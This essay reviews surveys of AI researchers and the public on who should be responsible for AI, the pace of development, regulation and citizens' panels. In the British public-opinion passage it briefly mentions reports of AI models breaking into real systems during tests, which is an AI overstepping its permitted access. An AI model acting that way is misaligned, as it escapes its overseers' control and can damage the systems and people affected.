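In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two thirds of researchers thought the creators of an AI system should be held responsible for what it does. This is close to Heather Douglas's view that scientists have the same duty of care as everyone else. But "creators" could mean individual engineers or the company that employs them, and holding them responsible for a system is different from letting them decide whether the research proceeds.

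Researchers seem reluctant to leave the decision to industry. A majority said technology companies play too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. They are no more willing to let the public set those priorities. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the same survey, concludes that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", meaning they would rather consult people about how to use AI than about which AI to develop.

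One reason may be that researchers think the public misunderstands the subject. In the 2023 survey, 55% of them said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. If they are right, that is a reason to inform people before asking them, but not to leave them out, because the researchers themselves disagree widely about the same risks.

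In a 2019 survey, researchers reported high trust in international bodies and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and little trust in national armed forces. A strong majority also wanted research institutions to review papers for possible harm before publication.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a more recent Delphi study, in which 272 experts answered questions in rounds and could revise their answers after seeing what the others said. They assigned responsibility mainly to frontier developers and those who govern AI, and considered users and the public among the most vulnerable. According to the study, this division of responsibility works only if developers and governments have adequate incentives.

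### What the public thinks about the pace

AP-NORC, a research centre that polls with the Associated Press, surveyed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026, and 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) give the full figures in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Fox News had found a similar majority in January 2026 (*Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*), as had Pew Research Center in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

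| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, registered voters, on the use of AI | 60% | about 30% | 6% | – |
| February, adults, on AI advancing | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| September, adults, on AI developing | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The share who say "too fast" hardly changes, although the questions differ. But in February, when people could say they were not sure, 21% chose "about right" or "too slow", compared with 35% in September, so some people who seem satisfied with the pace may have no firm opinion. Among those who chose a pace in February, 75% said it was too fast.

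In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. This doesn't show that they object to the pace, since people can be surprised by it and still welcome it.

Party differences also vary between polls. In a YouGov (2026) survey for the Economist, run from 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC's figures were 76% and 54%. President Trump argued against a slowdown between the two polls, which may have persuaded some Republicans, but the pollsters also used different samples and wording.

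CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that nearly three quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. The safety condition makes a pause easy to support, because few people would say they want unproven technology. Support might be lower if the question also mentioned delayed medicines or asked what would count as proof.

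People often agree with hopeful and fearful statements alike. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least

69.5 + 51.7 − 100 = 21.2%

expected both. A campaigner could quote either figure alone and give a misleading impression of what the public thinks.

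### Whom the public wants in charge

The Future of Life Institute also asked the public who should decide how AI that matches or surpasses human experts is developed. The most popular choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with the companies developing AI in fourth place. The public, like the researchers in 2019, favoured scientific and international bodies, although companies carry out most frontier research and no such body can currently stop them.

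Most Americans want their government to act on AI, but many doubt that it will do so well. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, the administration's main argument against a pause. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39% said neither could be trusted to do a good job. In the Fox News poll, 63% of voters doubted that the federal government could regulate AI properly.

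These answers are consistent if people think regulation is the government's job but the current government does it badly. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, a review of earlier polls, similarly finds that people trust neither technology companies nor governments to regulate AI effectively on their own. People with these views might accept an independent regulator more readily than a decision by the president or a company's board.

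People in Britain also prefer outside control. After the reports of AI models breaking into real systems during tests, YouGov asked Britons who was most accountable. About 56% chose the company that built and deployed the AI, and 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers. 64% supported making companies legally liable for damage, 61% supported stricter government regulation of testing, and 24% favoured self-regulation by the industry. Respondents were judging past incidents, so their views on who was to blame don't necessarily show whom they would want to approve the next test.

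### Where researchers and the public disagree most

Researchers and the public differ much more about AI's benefits than about its regulation. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 AI experts. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with only 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate it too much.

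O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared the 2024 researcher survey with a 2023 survey of the British public. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Yet both groups chose the same three harms most often: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The British public has not become much more hopeful since. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that in a 2026 survey of 2,000 people, 24% thought AI was positive for humanity and 39% disagreed.

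This disagreement would affect which projects each group would approve. If both groups put a project's expected harm at 50, but researchers expect a benefit of 80 and the public expects 30, researchers would go ahead and the public would not. Researchers may expect more benefit because they know what the technology can do, or because their careers depend on it. The public may also doubt that the benefits would reach people like them, and most researchers also worry that some people will benefit more than others.

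Some apparent disagreements between researchers and the public arise because more of the public answer "don't know". About 47% of university researchers said AI companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 37% of the British public. But 25% of the public said they didn't know, compared with 5% of researchers. Among those who gave an opinion, about 49% of each group supported requiring permission.

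### What people say after learning more

Polls mostly record what people think before they have studied a question. Philip Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science requires people to learn about the question first, and citizens' panels try to meet that requirement on a small scale. In 2019, two 18-member citizens' juries in England spent five days on whether an AI system should be able to explain its decisions if that made it less accurate. They heard from experts and then considered four uses of AI.

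The jurors preferred accuracy to explanations for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors with patients, but they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy for choosing job applicants and deciding which offenders to offer rehabilitation. A poll that asked only about "AI" would not have shown this difference. GovAI's review *What does the public think about AI?* also finds that support varies widely with the task. The British data regulator, which had helped commission the juries, advised organisations in its 2020 guidance to consider the context when they explain an AI system's decisions.

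In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a much larger exercise, which measured the opinions of 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States before and after they discussed chatbots. The participants read balanced briefing material, talked in small groups and questioned experts. By the end, somewhat more of them thought AI had a positive impact. Most also accepted chatbots that use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users know about it.

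Meta later gave its chatbot a memory of this kind, but OpenAI had already done so, and Meta might well have followed without consulting anybody. Meta also chose the subject. It asked participants how a chatbot should behave, but not whether the company should train more capable models, so a favourable result is not evidence that they consented to such training.

A panel can also meet too late to influence a decision. During Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024, 60 randomly selected residents spent three weekends preparing advice on AI for European leaders, after negotiators had agreed on the text of the EU's AI Act. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had more influence over recombinant DNA research in 1976 because the city had halted the riskier experiments while the board deliberated. A government that wanted the public's informed judgement on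 a training run would have to ask before the run began, and say in advance what it would do if the panel opposed it.
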